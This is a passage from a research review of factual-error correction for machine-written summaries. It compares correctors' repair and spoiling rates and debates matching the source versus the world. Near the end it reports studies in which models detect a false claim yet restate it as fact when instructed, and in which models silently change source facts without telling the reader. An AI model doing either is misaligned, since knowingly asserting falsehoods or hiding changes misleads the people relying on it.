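*TofuEval* also has a category for nuanced meaning shifts, in which a summary subtly twists what the source says. If the draft had said that Ana "has doubts about the flat", it would be debatable whether that follows from her being nervous about the deposit. No single word is wrong, so a critic that has to quote the faulty phrase would probably quote most of the sentence. Annotators are also likely to disagree more about such cases than about a wrong name.

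In interview summaries, models made errors more often when the topic came up only in passing. Between 8.8% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 29.1% (WizardLM-7B) of sentences contained an error when the summary was about a main topic, compared with 13.6% to 36.4% when it was about a passing one. For passing topics, the smaller models tended to add unsupported details, while GPT-3.5 Turbo more often wrote about something else in the conversation and occasionally stated that the document did not discuss the topic.

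Tang and colleagues also compared detectors on each type of error and found that specialized metrics caught every type better than language models did. They tested language models from 2023, and some newer models are now more accurate overall than those metrics.

A prompted corrector is not limited by the errors in a training set. Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt defining seven error types from *TofuEval*, including opinions stated as fact, modality errors and nuanced meaning shifts, and trained their critics on the feedback it wrote. They argue that correctors without written feedback are best suited to deleting or replacing simple errors, and that feedback can explain subtle errors more clearly.

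The critic models studied by Wadhwa and colleagues propose a wider range of edits. Wadhwa and colleagues examined 50 pieces of feedback from each of three models by hand. GPT-4 suggested inserting words in 30% of cases, the trained Llama 3 critic in 24% and the trained Llama 2 critic in 12%. The best SAMSum corrector of 2023 made only three additions among its 54 edits, all of them wrong. The critics' percentages count all suggested insertions, whether or not they were necessary or correct.

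Wadhwa and colleagues compare correction methods on all seven error types combined, so a method could repair nearly every wrong name but few modality errors and still get a good average. In their prompt for the training data, they already ask GPT-4 to name the type of each error. If people assigned these labels instead, researchers could calculate a repair rate for each type.

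## How much of a good summary is lost when its errors are fixed?

A corrector that repairs more errors usually edits more text, and every edit can harm the summary. In the draft sentence about Ben's boxes, a corrector should delete "from Leeds", but this could go wrong in four ways.

| Cost | What the corrector might write |
|---|---|
| Correct wording changed | Ben will carry the boxes over on Friday. |
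| Useful content removed | Nothing, because it deletes the whole sentence. |
| Grammar broken | Ben will bring the boxes from on Friday. |
| New error added | Ben will bring the boxes from York on Friday. |

Only the version with York is false. A factuality metric might accept the other three, so researchers have to measure lost content, broken grammar and unnecessary changes separately from factuality. Gao and colleagues' F0.5 score penalizes unnecessary changes, but most studies of correctors use other measures.

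### Deleting, shortening and rewriting on XSum

Fabbri and colleagues ran several correctors on the same XSum drafts, all written by BART. The table uses these measures:

- "Supported" is the percentage of entities in the summary that also appear in the article.
- "Kept" is the percentage of the reference summary's entities that appear in the summary.
- "Grammar" is a score out of 100 from a classifier trained to recognize acceptable English sentences.
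- "Edited" is the percentage of drafts that the corrector changed.
- "Adjusted" is a version of ROUGE-1 explained below.

| Corrector | Supported | Kept | Grammar | Edited | ROUGE-1 | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (draft) | 61.59 | 55.02 | 98.83 | – | 45.20 | 43.59 |
| SpanFact | 61.96 | 54.51 | 98.77 | 40.53 | 45.10 | 43.54 |
| SpanFact, cleaner training data | 74.26 | 45.20 | 98.44 | 60.27 | 43.44 | 43.45 |
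| CCGS | 64.80 | 53.22 | 98.54 | 15.07 | 44.89 | 43.57 |
| ReDRESS | 75.42 | 47.37 | 98.79 | 61.82 | 43.30 | 42.81 |
| FactPEGASUS deletion rules | 98.71 | 35.76 | 93.25 | 67.05 | 41.98 | 43.98 |
| CompEdit | 80.02 | 44.49 | 98.61 | 54.31 | 43.45 | 43.61 |
| ReDRESS, then CompEdit | 85.07 | 42.20 | 98.66 | 73.36 | 42.32 | 42.67 |

The deletion rules were the most thorough but lowered the grammar score by 5.6 points, compared with 0.2 for CompEdit. If the grammar score is the share of acceptable summaries, the deletion rules made about one in 12 of the summaries they edited ungrammatical.

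Every corrector also lowered the share of reference entities kept in the summary. This drop overstates the loss of useful content, because many entities in XSum's references don't appear in the article, and a corrector is right to remove them. ReDRESS kept more than CompEdit, probably because it can replace a name it removes with one from the article.

How often a model edits summaries is a poor indicator of how many errors it fixes. SpanFact, which Fabbri and colleagues rebuilt around BART for this comparison, edited 41% of the drafts but raised the share of supported entities by only 0.4 percentage points. It was trained to fill in blanks using reference summaries that contained unsupported details. When it was trained only on references whose entities all appear in the article, the gain was almost 13 points.

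Fabbri and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by training BART only on those cleaner references. The share of supported entities rose to 80.42%, about the same as with CompEdit, but the summaries kept fewer reference entities (41.47%) and had a lower adjusted score (41.32). Correcting summaries afterwards therefore lost less content than this simple form of prevention. Part of the difference may come from the smaller training set, since only about 52,000 of XSum's 204,000 training references passed the filter.

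### Why ROUGE falls when a correction is right

Suppose the reference summary also has Ben bringing the boxes "from Leeds on Friday", because its writer knew something that the dialogue doesn't mention. ROUGE-1 compares the words of a summary with those of the reference:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in summary + words in reference)

If the draft has the same nine-word sentence as the reference, its ROUGE score is 100%. Correctly deleting the unsupported detail "from Leeds" leaves seven words, all of them in the reference, but lowers the score to 14/16, or 87.5%.

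The adjusted score removes entities from the reference if they don't appear in the source. Without "Leeds", the reference has eight words. The draft then scores 94% and the correction 93%, so the penalty almost disappears.

The same happened on XSum. CompEdit lowered ordinary ROUGE-1 by 1.75 points but left the adjusted score unchanged, so almost all the content it seemed to lose was unsupported detail that also appeared in the references. ReDRESS lowered the ordinary score by 1.90 points and the adjusted score by 0.78. It rewrites more freely, so it probably also changed words that the references supported.

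The adjusted score can't measure whether a summary is readable. It ranks the deletion rules highest, although they damaged grammar by far the most. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, and removing an entity from a reference leaves the same kind of gap that the deletion rules leave in a summary.

Unsupported references can't explain large losses on CNN/DailyMail, where adjusting for them only raises the draft's score from 44.05 to 44.11. Yet when Balachandran and colleagues used FactEdit to correct CNN/DailyMail summaries in FRANK, ROUGE-L fell from 41.53 to 37.73 for BART's summaries and from 38.59 to 33.79 for BottomUp's. On XSum, where the drafts had many more errors, FactEdit lowered ROUGE-L by only about 0.1 points.

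FactEdit lost the most overlap with the reference summaries on CNN/DailyMail, where there was the least to correct, so much of what it changed there was probably correct wording or useful content. Such losses are avoidable, since none of the correctors in Fabbri and colleagues' comparison lowered ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail by more than 0.1 points.

### How often correctors spoil correct summaries

The best evidence on whether correction damages good summaries comes from the hand-labeled test set published with FactCC, because most of its roughly 500 news summaries were already correct. Several teams corrected these summaries and checked the results by hand.

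| Corrector | Faulty before | Repaired | Spoiled | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 62 of 503 | 11 | 5 | 56 |
| SpanFact, one blank at a time | 62 of 508 | 18 | 3 | 47 |
| SpanFact, all blanks at once | 62 of 508 | 16 | 4 | 50 |
| RFEC | 62 of 503 | 7 | 2 | 57 |
| ReDRESS, then CompEdit | 62 of 503 | at least 32 | not reported | 30 |

The last column is a net count, so newly spoiled summaries cancel out some of the repairs. Fabbri and colleagues give only this net count for ReDRESS with CompEdit. If this combination spoiled ten summaries, it must have repaired 42. RFEC's seven repairs and the net count of 57 imply that it spoiled two summaries. SpanFact's net counts are calculated from its repairs and wrong changes, but the score that Dong and colleagues report for filling all blanks at once implies 49 faulty summaries instead of 50.

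The count of three wrong changes by SpanFact is also a minimum. Dong and colleagues did not count cases in which it shortened a full name to a surname, or made a sentence less fluent because the software had marked an entity incorrectly. In their separate test, crowd workers found the corrected summary less factual than the draft in 11% to 19% of comparisons. Some of those judgments may be noise, but the gap between those percentages and SpanFact's spoiling rate of 0.7% is too large to treat the lower figure as settled.

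Cao and colleagues found that their corrector changed 39 of the 441 correct summaries and altered the meaning of five. The other 34 changes were mostly harmless, such as replacing "Obama" with "President Obama". The corrector changed only 19 faulty summaries, so two thirds of the summaries it edited had needed no correction.

Some of the corrector's changes introduced serious errors. One draft correctly reported that Sebastian Vettel had won the Malaysian Grand Prix, but the corrector changed the winner to Nico Rosberg, another driver in the article. In a story about executions with nitrogen gas, it changed "Nitrogen causes a quick loss of consciousness" to "Netherlands causes a quick loss of consciousness".

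Cao and colleagues' corrector changed 26.27% of the 5,710 unaltered reference summaries in their synthetic test set, compared with 8.8% of the correct machine-written summaries. People wrote the references and sometimes included wording or details that weren't in the article, which may have given the corrector more to change. The synthetic test also counted even harmless changes as failures.

Systems that edit more summaries probably also change more correct ones. On CNN/DailyMail, ReDRESS followed by CompEdit edited 44.53% of BART's summaries, although FRANK's annotators had found errors in only 27% of BART's summaries there. If the same error rate holds here, the two systems edited at least 24% of the correct summaries, even if they edited every faulty one.

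### Why a small spoiling rate matters

Suppose a share *p* of the drafts is faulty. A corrector repairs a share *r* of the faulty drafts and spoils a share *s* of the correct ones. After correction,

share of faulty summaries = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

The corrector does more good than harm only if *p*, the share of drafts that are faulty, is greater than *s* / (*r* + *s*). For Cao and colleagues' corrector, *r* is 17.7% and *s* is 1.1%, so more than 6% of the drafts must be faulty. For SpanFact, when it fills one blank at a time, the threshold is 2.3%.

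In Vectara's results from November 2025, the best summarizer produced faulty summaries 3.3% of the time, or 33 in every 1,000. At the rates measured in 2020, Cao and colleagues' corrector would repair about six of those 33 but introduce errors into 11 correct summaries, leaving more faulty summaries than before. SpanFact would repair about ten and introduce errors into six or seven.

These estimates are rough. The corrector spoiled 5 of 441 summaries, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 2.6% and puts the break-even point between 2% and 13%. Recent summarizers' errors may also be harder to repair than those in the test set, which would raise the break-even point further. As summarizers make fewer errors, a corrector has to spoil a smaller share of good summaries to remain useful.

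### Edits that don't fit the rest of the summary

An edit can fix an error and still spoil the text around it. Suppose a draft reads, "Ben paid the deposit on Monday. He is nervous about it." Changing "Ben" to "Ana" corrects the first sentence, but "He" now refers to nobody, or to the landlord if the summary has just mentioned him. Similarly, if an edit says the landlord only "might" allow the dog, a later sentence beginning "Now that the landlord has agreed" no longer makes sense.

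Cao and colleagues give an example from a report on a shipwreck off Haiti. The authorities had identified eight men and three women among the dead, but the draft summary had "three women and three women". The corrector changed one "three" to "eight", the number in the article, but left the word "women" after it, producing "eight women and three women".

Each XSum summary is only one sentence long, so its grammar score can't show whether a correction would leave a broken pronoun or a contradiction in the next sentence. CNN/DailyMail summaries have about three sentences, and the same classifier scored them almost equally before and after correction. But it was trained on individual sentences, so it may miss problems between sentences.

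Human fluency ratings are similarly limited. Balachandran and colleagues' annotators gave FactEdit 4.75 out of 5 and Cao and colleagues' corrector 4.58, but they rated only single-sentence XSum summaries and had no drafts to compare them with.

### Leaving correct drafts alone

The simplest protection against over-correction is a detector that lets correct drafts skip editing. Balachandran and colleagues admit that FactEdit often rewrites correct summaries, and they recommend filtering drafts with FactCC first on datasets such as CNN/DailyMail. The table shows DAE scores for summaries from FRANK.

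| CNN/DailyMail summarizer | Draft | FactEdit on all drafts | FactEdit on flagged drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 72.57 | 78.86 | 81.71 |
| BertSum | 82.29 | 79.43 | 82.86 |
| Pointer-generator | 93.14 | 90.29 | 90.86 |

FactEdit lowered BertSum's score without the filter and raised it slightly with the filter. The filter did little for the pointer-generator, whose summaries were already the most consistent. On XSum, the filter made almost no difference because FactCC flagged most of the drafts.

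FactCC scores also improved with the filter, but this is weaker evidence because the filter used FactCC to select which drafts to edit. A draft that FactCC has already labeled faulty can hardly get a worse label after correction.

An imperfect detector can still lower the break-even point. MiniCheck, which Wadhwa and colleagues used in DCR, caught 64% of the faulty sentences on TofuEval. Its balanced accuracy of 73.6% implies that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the correct ones. If it did equally well on whole news summaries, and if its mistakes were unrelated to the corrector's, Cao and colleagues' corrector would make 36% fewer repairs but spoil 83% fewer summaries. It would then break even when 1.7% of the drafts are faulty, instead of 6%.

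In DCR, the detector reduced the number of summaries edited. With GPT-4 as critic and refiner, DCR left 51% of the TofuEval summaries and 25% of the UltraChat summaries unchanged. Without the detector, GPT-4 left 8% and 4% unchanged.

### Asking for as few changes as possible

Wadhwa and colleagues also instructed their models to make as few changes as possible. The table shows how many words the models added, deleted or replaced in the summaries they edited. The percentages are relative to the length of the draft.

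| Critic and refiner | TofuEval (53 words) | UltraChat (about 234 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, trained | 22 words (41%) | 62 words (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 33 words (61%) | 111 words (47%) |
| Llama 2, trained | 44 words (83%) | 133 words (57%) |

These are large changes for models instructed to edit as little as possible. The minimal correction of the draft about Ana and Ben fixes five errors by changing six of its 36 words, or 17%. Some summaries may have needed more editing, since correcting a misleading sentence can mean replacing most of it. But Llama 2 edited about twice as many words as Llama 3 and improved fewer summaries, so at least some of Llama 2's changes were unnecessary.

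Wadhwa and colleagues argue from examples that the corrections preserve the meaning, style and structure of the drafts. They say they put factual consistency ahead of preservation. On UltraChat, all three versions of DCR made the summaries they edited 7% to 15% shorter. The word counts don't show how much of the missing text was wrong.

DCR's refiner receives all the feedback at once, so it can change "Ben" to "Ana" in one sentence and "He" to "She" in the next. This works only if the refiner links the two sentences, because the detector may have marked the second as correct and the critic may have produced no feedback on it.

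### Checking the text again after the edit

A system can also evaluate its correction and discard it if it is no better than the draft. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use this approach for long answers to questions, rather than summaries. Their system works in a loop:

1. It splits the answer into short statements and searches the web for evidence on each.
2. It links the statements and the evidence in a network of supporting and contradicting relations, then calculates how likely each statement is to be true.
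3. A language model rewrites the answer, using the false and unverified statements and the evidence against the false ones.
4. The system calculates the factual precision of the new answer, which is the share of its statements that the evidence supports. It keeps the new answer only if precision has risen.

The loop ends when precision is high enough or stops improving.

Human annotators examined 30 answers that FactCorrector had corrected. Before correction, the answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong statements and 4.4 right ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong statements but fully preserved only 60.9% of the right ones. It partly preserved another 9.2% and lost 27.7%. Per answer, it fixed about 1.5 wrong statements and lost about 1.2 right ones on average. The sample is small, and results varied widely between answers.

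The check in step 4 can't prevent such losses, because precision doesn't count the true statements the corrector removed. Suppose an answer has five true statements and two false ones, for a precision of 71%. If the corrector deletes both false statements and three of the true ones, precision rises to 100% and the system accepts the result. A better check would also require the statements already judged true to reappear in the new answer.

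Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested correctors on 100 true claims that needed no change. Each came with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it, so the test was harder than most real cases. A language model judged whether each output meant the same as the original claim. FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 60% to 97% of the claims, depending on the model it used. The same models preserved the meaning of only 17% to 40% when prompted to correct the claims from their own knowledge.

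Correctors can also harm answers that are mostly right. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector and four other correction methods, each with four models, on answers to history questions in which about 89% of the statements were already accurate. Precision fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of the other methods and models. FactCorrector's precision stayed the same or rose slightly with every model, but the experiment measured precision with the same assessment program that FactCorrector uses to decide whether to keep a correction. This design nearly guaranteed that FactCorrector's precision would not fall.

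### When is a new summary the better choice?

Light editing works poorly if most of the draft is wrong, as in BottomUp's drafts on XSum. Fabbri and colleagues' results for these drafts and for BART's are below. "Links" is the percentage of grammatical links between words that DAE classified as supported by the article.

| XSum summaries | Supported entities | Links | Adjusted ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
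| BottomUp, draft | 43.31 | 41 | 26.28 |
| BottomUp, corrected by CompEdit | 79.74 | 54 | 28.40 |
| BottomUp, corrected by ReDRESS | 82.11 | 85 | 31.62 |
| BART, draft | 61.59 | 83 | 43.59 |
| BART, corrected by CompEdit | 80.02 | 88 | 43.61 |

CompEdit removed most of BottomUp's unsupported names and numbers, but almost half of the links in the shortened sentences still lacked support. ReDRESS, which can rewrite the whole summary, raised the share of supported links from 41% to 85% and brought the text closer to the reference. Heavy rewriting was less useful with UniLM, a stronger summarizer. ReDRESS lowered the adjusted ROUGE-1 score from 40.74 to 40.33, while CompEdit raised it to 40.93.

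The BART rows suggest that an even better option for BottomUp's articles is to summarize them again with BART and lightly correct the results with CompEdit. These summaries have about as many supported entities as BottomUp's rewritten drafts, slightly more supported links and far more in common with the reference summaries. ReDRESS is itself a BART model, so someone who can run it to fix a bad draft could use a BART summarizer to write a good one.

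Dong and colleagues compared SpanFact, which copies phrases into blanks in the draft, with an older model that receives the draft with the same blanks but rewrites the whole text word by word. On CNN/DailyMail, rewriting lowered both factuality scores for all four summarizers, while SpanFact raised them. On XSum, the two methods had similar factuality scores, but rewriting lowered ROUGE more. With BertSumAbs, for example, ROUGE-1 fell from 37.78 to 34.22 after rewriting and to 36.44 with SpanFact. The older model was also weaker than BERT, on which SpanFact is based, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much each method rewrites.

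When a summary is known to be faulty, generating a new one may be safer than using an older corrector. On the FactCC test set, Cao and colleagues' corrector left 51 of the 62 faulty summaries (82%) faulty. Only 12% of all the summaries in that set had errors, so a second summary of the same article might well be correct. The chance of an error in the second summary is probably higher than 12%, because a summarizer that made an error on an article once may make another, but it would have to exceed 82% before the corrector was the better choice. ReDRESS with CompEdit left at most 30 of the 62 faulty, which makes the decision closer.

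Language models have made new summaries easy to produce, and these can be more factually consistent than edited ones. On DeFacto, GPT-3.5 mostly wrote new summaries instead of editing the drafts, and it had a higher DAE score than T0pp, which had learned from human corrections. But all of a new summary has to be checked, including the parts that were right in the draft.

Wadhwa and colleagues mention another reason to keep the draft, which is that it may have taken a lot of resources to produce. They treat editing as part of the task and don't compare it with generating a new summary, although code generation researchers often compare editing with starting over.

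The choice depends on more than the number of errors. The draft about Ana and Ben has an error in every sentence, but it covers the right events in a sensible order, so a few small edits can correct it. If it had described an invented quarrel over the deposit, correcting the names and amounts would not have helped.

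## Should a summary be corrected to match its source or the world?

Suppose an article says that Tesla launched its Model S in 2008, but the draft summary gives the real year, 2012, without comment. The draft contradicts its source, so by the standard of factual consistency it contains an error, and a corrector should change 2012 to 2008. But that correction would mislead a reader who wants to know when the car came out.

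The two standards agree when the article is right and the summary is wrong. They can disagree when the article is wrong or silent.

| Year in the article | Year in the summary | Consistent with the article? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2008 | No | No |
| 2008 | 2008 | Yes | No |
| 2008 | 2012 | No | Yes |
| None | 2012 | No | Yes |

People often read a summary to find out what a document says, mistakes included. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. If a summary corrects his nationality and period, someone who reads only the summary won't learn that the student got both wrong. Lawyers, doctors and scientists may likewise need to know exactly what a faulty record contains.

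A news reader may care more about the event than about the article. One machine-written summary referred to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", although the article called him only "Mr Juncker". *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) argues that such details help readers understand a summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) notes that researchers have not agreed on the question, and accepts unsupported details if they are true and improve the summary.

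This argument is stronger for the last row of the table than for the third. Juncker's title adds to the article without contradicting it, but changing the year hides a disagreement from the reader.

### Unsupported details that are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung measured how often details unsupported by the source article are true. Two of them and three graduate students checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries generated by BART, using Wikipedia and Google when the article lacked the information. The articles supported 67.7%. Of the total, another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. A corrector that deletes every unsupported name, date or number would therefore remove slightly more true details than false or unconfirmable ones.

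They also built a classifier to tell the two kinds apart without looking anything up. It compares two probabilities for each entity *e*, where *c* is the rest of the summary and *x* is the article:

prior = *p*(*e* | *c*)

posterior = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*)

An article about a Mr Juncker who addresses the European Parliament should make "Jean-Claude" much more likely, even though the first name never appears in it, but should do little for an invented name. The classifier labels each entity based on the labels of the 20 entities with the most similar probabilities. It classified entities as true or false with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for checking whether the entity appears in the article. Because it relies on what language models have learned, it would probably also classify a common misconception as true, or the name of an officeholder who has since left.

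CompEdit often left the names of world leaders in place when it shortened summaries. These were failures if a summary should match its source. A reader who wants background might find the names useful, but CompEdit could not check whether they were right.

### Checking a draft against the web

A corrector meant to make text match the world, not just its source, needs evidence from outside that source. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built such a corrector around PaLM, a Google language model.

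1. PaLM writes questions that cover every claim in the draft. For the Model S, one might be "When did Tesla launch the Model S?"
2. Google Search returns five pages for each question. A separate model ranks passages of four sentences by relevance and keeps the best one.
3. PaLM works out how the draft and the passage would each answer the question, and decides whether the answers agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words to change and edits the draft. RARR rejects very large edits.
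5. RARR returns the edited text with up to five passages as evidence.

The tests covered answers to questions, chains of reasoning and replies in conversations, but no summaries. On factual questions, human annotators found that RARR raised the share of sentences its evidence fully supported from 35.4% to 43.4%. EFEC, an older corrector, reached 48.3% with the same evidence, but it preserved the intent of only 16% of the texts, compared with 90% for RARR. EFEC often lost the intent by condensing a whole passage into one sentence.

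Over half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits. RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence for or against it. No web page records where Ben keeps his boxes, so RARR would probably leave "from Leeds" in the draft about Ana and Ben. Searching the web is of little use for correcting summaries of private conversations or a patient's notes.

Retrieved evidence can also introduce errors. One draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. Gao, Dai and colleagues stress that having a source doesn't make a claim correct, and that RARR doesn't judge whether a source is trustworthy. It relies on whatever the search engine ranks first instead of on a single document.

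Chain-of-verification (CoVe) also turns claims into questions, but in its original form the model answers them from memory. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, plan questions about it, answer them and revise the draft. In their example, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and it removes her from the list.

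The model does better if it can't see the draft while it answers, because it tends to repeat the mistakes in it. On 56 questions that asked for lists of people, 17% of the names in Llama 65B's original answers were right. CoVe raised this to 29% when the model could see the draft and to 36% when it couldn't. Much of the gain came from shorter lists. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

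*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) objects that a model may give the same wrong answer twice if it has learned a false fact, especially in specialized fields such as engineering.

### Does searching help with news summaries?

Vladika and colleagues tested both methods on their 819 news summaries, with GPT-4o mini as the language model. They compared corrections based on the model's own knowledge, on short results ("snippets") from three search engines, and on the original article. The table gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much the corrected summary contradicts the correct one (lower is better) and one for factuality, as graded by a language model (higher is better).

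| Evidence | RARR: contradiction | RARR: factuality | CoVe: contradiction | CoVe: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 40 | 62 | 42 | 45 |
| DuckDuckGo | 40 | 49 | 41 | 42 |
| Google | 32 | 56 | 34 | 50 |
| Bing | 35 | 60 | 35 | 46 |
| Original article | 19 | 67 | 18 | 63 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that correction needs external search. The contradiction scores for Google and Bing support this, but RARR's factuality grade was higher without a search engine than with one. The original article was clearly the best evidence for both methods, but the test favors it because the correct summaries were written to match the articles.

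Longer extracts from the web pages didn't help. When RARR used passages from full articles, its factuality grade was 50 or 51 with all three engines, and more of its output was unrelated to the correct summary.

Using search to correct a summary can change what the summary is about. In one example, the article reported the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, a struggling company, but the draft summary called the company "thriving". With Bing, RARR changed this to "struggling" and kept the draft's form. CoVe also mentioned the financial struggles, but added that the company had shut down and that its chairman had stepped down. It also reported the arrest and then said there was no information about it. The additions probably came from later news, so even if they were all true, the result was no longer a summary of that article.

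Xie and Ni's MECV combines the article with outside evidence, following the journalistic practice of confirming a claim with several independent sources. The two models that check each claim receive the first 2,000 characters of the article, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles and five web snippets. MECV has no rule for resolving disagreements between these sources. If the article dates the Model S to 2008 and Wikipedia dates it to 2012, MECV leaves the choice to each model.

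MECV barely improved the summaries. Xie and Ni didn't test a version that used only the article, so the experiment doesn't show whether Wikipedia and the web contributed anything. They also used summaries from the same benchmark as Vladika and colleagues, which counts a summary as correct if it matches its article, so neither study can show how well a corrector works when the article itself is wrong.

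### Models that correct the source without being asked

Li and colleagues did test wrong sources. They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other entities in two ways. The "hard" method asks GPT-4o for a different entity of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. The "soft" method starts from *v*, the list of numbers by which BERT represents the entity, and adds random noise *δ*:

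*v̂* = *v* + *αδ*

The word in BERT's vocabulary closest to *v̂* becomes the replacement. With *α* at 0.1, the usual setting, "Einstein" might become "Bohr".

They then asked eight models to summarize the altered texts. A replaced entity counted as restored if the original appeared in the summary and the replacement didn't. Most entities appeared in neither form, since summaries leave a lot out. The table therefore also gives restorations as a share of entities that appeared in at least one form, calculated from the published rates.

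| Model | Soft: restored | Soft: share of those mentioned | Hard: restored | Hard: share of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
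| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |

Larger models generally restored more entities, perhaps because they know more facts. The two reasoning models did not fit this pattern well, since o4-mini restored about twice as many as o1. The risk of restoration was greatest for the entities that matter most to a summary. When Li and colleagues altered only entities central to the text, GPT-4o restored 20.5% of soft replacements.

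Some of these restorations may not come from the model's memory, because the original name may have survived elsewhere in the text and the model could have copied it. When Li and colleagues excluded entities that occurred more than once, GPT-4o's rate for hard replacements in the first quarter of a text fell from 4.4% to 1.7%.

The effect also appeared in other tasks. GPT-4o restored 10.5% of soft replacements when asked to rephrase a text while preserving its meaning. In a multiple-choice test about the altered texts, GPT-4.1 chose the answer given in the text 64% of the time with hard replacements and only 40% with soft ones.

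Adding an instruction to use only the given text, and no internal knowledge, roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with soft replacements. Correctors that prompt a language model may need the same instruction. Without it, a model asked to make a summary match its source could use its own knowledge to change 2008 to 2012, even though 2008 matches the source. Li and colleagues didn't test correctors, however.

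### Models that let false claims pass

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One was for the key features of the Model S "when it first launched in 2008". DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the date was wrong when it received the request alone. When the prompt also included a required format, an instruction to stick to the outline and a mention of a literature review, the model wrote about a debut in 2008.

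GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when it saw them alone, but when context was added, it accepted 90% of the corrected claims in at least one of up to ten versions. The rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight models. This measure produces high rates because it counts a single lapse in up to ten tries. In a separate test of the combined context, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4%.

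GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the claims when the request set only a length limit, and 90% when it was also told to state the claim as fact without caveats. Measurements inside a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, suggested that the false words were about as unexpected to the model with the added context as without it. Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model detects the error but follows the request anyway.

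Both findings can hold because the two experiments involve different kinds of correction. A summarizer can restore a name by changing a word or two, and the rest of the passage often still fits the original name. A false claim in a request usually calls for an open objection, which the added instructions discourage. Neither behavior is universal. In Li and colleagues' summarization test, every model kept the altered entity more often than it restored the original.

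In both cases, the reader gets no warning. A summary that mentioned the conflict would usually name both entities, as in "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro". When Li and colleagues replaced names throughout the text, the original and replacement names both appeared in the summary for at most 1.6% of replaced entities, and some of those cases were confusions rather than corrections.

### Three ways to handle a conflict

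A corrector can follow the source and write that the Model S launched in 2008. This approach suits summaries of court records and student essays, and any other summary that stands in for a particular document. It is also the only workable choice when the source is private. A corrector that follows the source should also remove Juncker's title, unless its instructions allow background information.

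Correcting the summary to match outside evidence gives 2012. This may suit a news digest whose readers care about the event and won't read the article. The publisher has to decide which sources to trust and how recent they should be, and should probably stop presenting the text as a summary of one article.

The third option is to follow the source and flag the conflict, as in "The article dates the launch to 2008, but other sources give 2012." This requires checking the summary against the article, then the article against the world. Keeping the two checks separate prevents the second from changing the summary's account of the article without notice. The flag could draw on RARR's evidence passages, and putting it in a note beside the summary would leave the draft's wording unchanged.

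Flags take up space and attention, and a bad search result would produce a false one. If RARR had flagged the MeTV page instead of acting on it, the text would have kept the correct channel, NBC, with an unnecessary warning next to it. A reader can dismiss the warning but has no way of noticing a silent change to MeTV.
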